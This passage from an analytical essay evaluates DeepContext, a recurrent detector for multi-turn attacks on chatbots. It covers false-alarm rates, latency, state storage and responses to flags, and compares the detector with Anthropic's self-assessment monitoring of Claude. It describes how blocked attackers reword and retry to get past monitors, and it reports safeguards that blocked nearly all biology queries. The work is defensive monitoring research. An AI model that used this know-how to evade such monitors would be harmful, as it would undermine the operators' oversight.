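| 1 in 10,000 | 0.075% | 0.0083% | 0.0009% |

If 1 conversation in 1,000 is an attack and half the flags should be correct, the detector can flag at most 0.083% of harmless conversations. DeepContext's false positive rate is about 42 times as high. A higher threshold would lower it, but Albrethsen and colleagues don't report how many attacks DeepContext would still catch at 0.083%.

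DeepContext's test is also too small to measure such a low false-alarm rate. If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless conversations, the 95% upper limit for its true rate is about 3/n. The test has 800 harmless conversations, so even with no false alarms the upper limit would be 0.37%. Showing that the rate is below 0.083% would take about 3,600 harmless conversations without a false alarm, ideally from the operator's own traffic.

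### False alarms over many turns

Even a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per turn adds up in a long harmless conversation. If the turns are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 turns is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9%.

To keep the rate for a 50-turn conversation at 0.083%, the detector could raise only about one false alarm per 60,000 turns.

A recurrent detector's scores are correlated across turns, because each hidden state retains much of the previous one. If a harmless message raises one score close to the threshold, the next few scores will probably be high too. Users also tend to stay on the same subject, so whatever misled the detector once is likely to mislead it again.

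This dependence changes how many users the false alarms affect. In 1,000 harmless conversations of 50 turns each, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per turn produces about 50 flagged turns. If the flags are independent, they affect about 49 conversations. If they come in runs of ten, they affect at most five, but each of those users gets ten alarms. Requiring two flags in a row before raising an alarm would prevent nearly all the false alarms in the first case, but all five users in the second case would still get alarms.

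The false alarm rate per turn may rise in long chats if the model's hidden state drifts. An operator therefore has to count false alarms on complete harmless conversations of different lengths.

### Latency and hardware

Albrethsen and colleagues measured the average time each system took per turn, running the local models on an A100, a powerful data-centre GPU:

| System | Average time per turn | Includes network delay |
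|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 4 ms | No |
| DeBERTa prompt injection | 4 ms | No |
| DeepContext | 19 ms | No |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43 ms | No |
| Qwen3Guard | 64 ms | No |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 77 ms | Yes |
| Google Model Armor | 81 ms | Yes |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 125 ms | No |
| AWS Prompt Attack Guardrails | 235 ms | Yes |
| GPT-5-nano | 317 ms | Yes |

Albrethsen and colleagues treat network delay as inherent to the cloud services because customers can't run them locally. That is reasonable for an operator choosing between the products as sold, but the figures don't show that DeepContext computes faster than the AWS service. DeepContext would also have a network delay if it ran as a cloud service.

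DeepContext needs only 2 GB of GPU memory, so it can also run on the much smaller T4. The paper gives no memory figures for the other systems, but Llama Guard 4's 12 billion weights alone take 24 GB at two bytes each. On a free cloud instance without a GPU, DeepContext took 474 milliseconds, 25 times as long as with one.

Processing one message at a time, DeepContext could handle about 53 messages per second on a GPU and about two on the free instance. A service with a million user messages a day receives about 12 per second on average, so it would need one GPU or six free instances, plus spare capacity for busy hours. The published times are averages, so they don't show how long the slowest messages take or what happens under heavy load.

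Even a detector that takes 474 milliseconds need not delay the user. The operator can start the detector and the assistant model at the same time and hold back the reply until the score is ready. If the assistant model takes half a second to produce its first words, the user waits no longer than they would without the detector. However, the operator spends compute on the start of some replies that it then blocks.

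### What happens to the stored state

Storing a state of about 12 KB for each of a million open conversations takes about 12 GB. The operator also has to record which turn each state belongs to and which version of the detector produced it, because both matter when the conversation or the detector changes.

Suppose a user has sent nine messages and then edits the fifth. The current state mixes the old fifth message with everything after it, and the GRU can't remove it, so the operator has to return to the state after message 4. The operator can save a copy of the state after every message, which takes about 250 kilobytes for a conversation of 20 messages, or keep the text and run the detector over the first four messages again, which takes about 76 milliseconds at DeepContext's speed. If the user only asks for a new reply, a detector that encodes only user messages needs no correction.

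Returning the detector to an earlier state also discards evidence. Claude, Anthropic's assistant model, can end some abusive conversations. Jackson (2025) reported in *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations and Protect ‘Model Welfare’* that users could still edit and retry earlier messages after Claude ended a conversation, or start a new chat immediately. If the detector returns to the earlier state after every edit, it scores a tenth rewording of a refused request as if it were the first. Keeping the old state would preserve the evidence, but the detector would then score a conversation that the assistant model never received. It might be better to restore the earlier state and separately record the number of abandoned versions and their highest score.

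A new session also resets the state to zero, unless the operator carries it over.

Updating the detector makes all saved states unusable, because a state works only with the weights that produced it. Replacing just the encoder has the same effect, since the GRU was trained on the old encoder's embeddings. The operator can let open conversations finish on the old version, which means running two detectors for a while. The operator can also recompute each state from the text when the user's next message arrives. For a million conversations with seven messages each, that would take about 37 hours on one GPU at DeepContext's published speed, though batching messages would shorten it. Resetting every state to zero is simplest, but the detector then loses the earlier messages of any attack in progress.

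Albrethsen and colleagues suggest that companies could use the hidden states as a compact audit trail instead of storing and reviewing large text logs, but this seems impractical. A reviewer can't interpret 2,048 numbers, and old states can't be compared with new ones after a model update. Companies would still need the text to recompute the states or check whether a flag was correct.

### What each response to a flag tolerates

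How many false alarms an operator can accept depends on what it does with a flag.

| Response | Time available | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Block the reply | Until the user expects an answer | A harmless user gets no answer |
| Run a slower second check | A few seconds | A harmless user waits longer |
| Send the conversation to a person | Hours or days | A reviewer reads a harmless conversation |

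Blocking is the only one of these that stops harmful output by itself, but it requires the lowest error rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows how much false alarms can reduce a model's usefulness. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when testers counted refusals caused by its safeguards as failures. Anthropic says it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it was concerned about their potential for misuse. A company may accept many false alarms when a missed attack could be catastrophic, but that reason applies to few ordinary chatbots.

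A milder response is to redirect the user to a less capable model. Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5 does this, with a visible notice, for its restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. On a benchmark of agent tasks described in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, 17.6% of redirected tasks passed, compared with 22.8% of those Fable 5 handled itself. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much redirection lowers the pass rate, but the weaker model evidently still did useful work.

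Mishra and colleagues list other responses short of blocking, including a warning, extra steps for the user, an audit log and a stricter policy for the rest of the session. Albrethsen and colleagues propose reducing an assistant's access to sensitive databases as the score approaches the threshold, or asking a person to approve its actions. They present this as future work and haven't tested it.

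A second check can remove many false alarms, and it needs to run only on flagged conversations. In the example of 100,000 conversations, DeepContext would flag 3,580. Suppose the second check confirms 90% of the real attacks and 2% of the false alarms. About 75 attacks and 70 harmless conversations would remain flagged, so just over half the flags would be correct, while overall recall would fall from 83% to 75%. But the second check may well flag the same harmless conversations as the first. If it confirms 20% of the false alarms instead, about 700 would remain and only one flag in ten would be correct.

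Flags can wait for human review, but reviewing many of them takes a lot of time. If a reviewer needs five minutes per conversation, the 3,580 flags take almost 300 hours, or 3.6 hours for each attack found. The more successful version of the second check leaves 145 flags, which take about 12 hours.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the chats for harmful biological content. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Contractors' chats may not resemble public traffic, but the case shows that an operator should identify its own testing before using the number of flags to estimate misuse.

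Before blocking anything, an operator can run the detector in logging-only mode. Companies already do this with web application firewalls, which filter malicious requests to websites. Cloudflare's *Always-on detections* (2026) explains that security teams usually log matches first to learn which rules are safe to use for blocking. Without a blocking rule, Cloudflare can run its detection after forwarding the request, so the detection adds no delay. Logging would also let the operator see how a suspected jailbreak ends, which isn't possible once the conversation is blocked. However, harmful replies still reach users during this period.

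### Claude's self-assessment

Anthropic also monitors live traffic at the conversation level, but uses Claude itself as the detector. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 16 October 2026) describes the system. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether there was a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation.

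Claude judges the whole conversation using its KV cache, the intermediate results that a Transformer keeps for every token it has already processed. This method is closer to transcript concatenation with the earlier work cached, and is not a recurrent detector.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't count attacks that both missed. It also isn't directly comparable to DeepContext's recall of 83%, which comes from a different set of conversations and a different kind of label.

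The system adds little computation because Claude has already processed the conversation. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the added computation at about ten output tokens per assessment and less than 2% on production traffic. Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a Bengali report, gives Anthropic's figure for its earlier safeguard as about 24%.

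A developer can get a judgment on the full conversation for little extra computation, which weakens one argument for a recurrent detector. But the quality of the judgment depends heavily on the model. According to 凤凰网, the smallest of four models tested caught only about 16% of violations at a 1% false-positive rate, while the largest caught 96%. A company that runs a small assistant model, or has no control over its cache, might still do better with a separate detector.

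Anthropic has used self-assessment as an additional layer of defence since June 2026. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes it as passive monitoring that flags conversations for investigation but doesn't block them. Anthropic relies on other safeguards to block them. It may retain flagged conversations under its existing policies.

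Self-assessment did much worse when tested for blocking. 凤凰网 reports that it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because a blocked attacker learns immediately which message triggered the block and can try again. Offline monitoring doesn't give attackers this feedback. A recurrent detector used for blocking would have the same problem, however well it did on fixed transcripts.

Working offline also lets Anthropic combine flags. Every night, the system groups them by organisation and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in one day to the safety team. This can make a false-positive rate of 1% manageable. If a harmless account has ten conversations in a day, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of three or more flags is about 1 in 9,000. At a detection rate of 78%, an account with ten harmful conversations would almost certainly get at least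 three. But errors within an account are not independent. A security company may ask alarming but legitimate questions all day, so a person still has to review the flags.

凤凰网 reports that the system identified more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse from a single customer, and that Anthropic reported them to the US authorities' partner organisation for such cases. In September it also led Anthropic to a group using Claude to automate large-scale investment fraud. These cases show that monitoring conversations can be useful in practice, though repeated misuse by one account is easier to find than a single gradual attack.

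No operator seems to have published comparable results for a recurrent detector. The published evidence for DeepContext consists of benchmarks and a public demonstration. Mishra and colleagues estimated false alarms on public chat collections, not on customers' production logs. A useful report on live use would give the number of flags per 1,000 conversations, the share that reviewers confirmed and the false-alarm rate by conversation length. It would also need a reviewed sample of unflagged conversations to estimate how many attacks the detector missed.
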